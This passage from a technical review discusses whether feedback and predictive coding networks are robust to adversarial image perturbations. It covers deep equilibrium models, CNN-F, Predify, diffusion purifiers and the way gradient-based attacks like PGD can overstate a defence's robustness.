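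Here $\lambda$ is the amount of variation along $u$, and $\beta_c$ holds the last layer's weights for the class. The network keeps only the directions with high scores, on the theory that an attacker can exploit the others more easily. Singh's team reports consistent gains on several datasets under adaptive and transfer attacks, with no extra running time. The resulting network is an ordinary feedforward one, so standard attacks apply without unrolling. If part of the benefit of feedback comes from ignoring unreliable directions, as it does in the two-pixel network, a designer may be able to get that part of the benefit without a feedback loop.

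### Deep equilibrium models

Deep equilibrium models settle to a fixed point, as predictive coding networks do, but they have no generative model or prediction errors. According to Mansingh and colleagues, researchers expected them to resist small perturbations because a fixed point attracts nearby activities. Experiments contradicted this expectation, and several early evaluations had used inexact gradients. These models now usually depend on adversarial training for robustness.

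The tests by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, are the clearest warning for predictive coding because accuracy collapsed under attacks that used suitable gradients or no gradients. Tests of a predictive coding network that stops early or averages its outputs over iterations should likewise include attacks on its intermediate states.

Three of the same researchers later tried to make the intermediate states more robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial training does too little to control those states, which tend to give uncertain predictions. Their method gradually updates the input during the iterations to make the predictions more certain, and computes the training loss at randomly chosen iterations. They report that this made the models substantially more robust, enough to beat strong feedforward baselines.

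CNN-F already does something similar by applying a classification loss at every iteration. But Huang and colleagues made its adversarial training images by attacking only the first pass, so the network did not learn from perturbations aimed at its later outputs. Attacking a randomly chosen iteration during training would be a natural extension.

### How far the results carry over

Predictive coding networks run fewer iterations than most of these defences. CNN-F runs two to five and Predify about fifteen, whereas a diffusion purifier may take hundreds of steps. Computing exact gradients therefore takes much less computation for predictive coding, and long chains of derivatives are less likely to make an attack fail. This makes the networks easier to test, and easier to break if their apparent robustness depends on poor gradients.

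PGD can still miss adversarial perturbations when a defence's computation is short and smooth. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a denoising network in front. Every operation is differentiable, and a skip connection gives the gradient a direct route to the pixels. Accuracy still stayed at about 80% to 90% under standard PGD, while other attacks could break the classifiers completely. The direct upward path in Predify therefore doesn't guarantee that PGD will find the worst perturbations.

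Training the feedback and the classifier together is a more promising difference. Most purifiers are add-ons, so re-testing them doesn't show whether joint training produces better weights. It might, and CNN-F's adversarial training probably gives it some robustness that no improved attack would remove. But the defence that makes altered views agree and the one that takes a single learned step were also trained jointly with the classifier, and their accuracy still fell to 3.7% and 12.6% respectively.

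Feedback at every layer seems less likely to make a defence robust. Closed-loop control also corrects every layer, and a simple attack on its final pass defeated it. Its corrections don't use information from higher layers. That information might help when the higher layers are right, but under attack they are often the most wrong, because the perturbation's effect tends to grow as it moves up the network.
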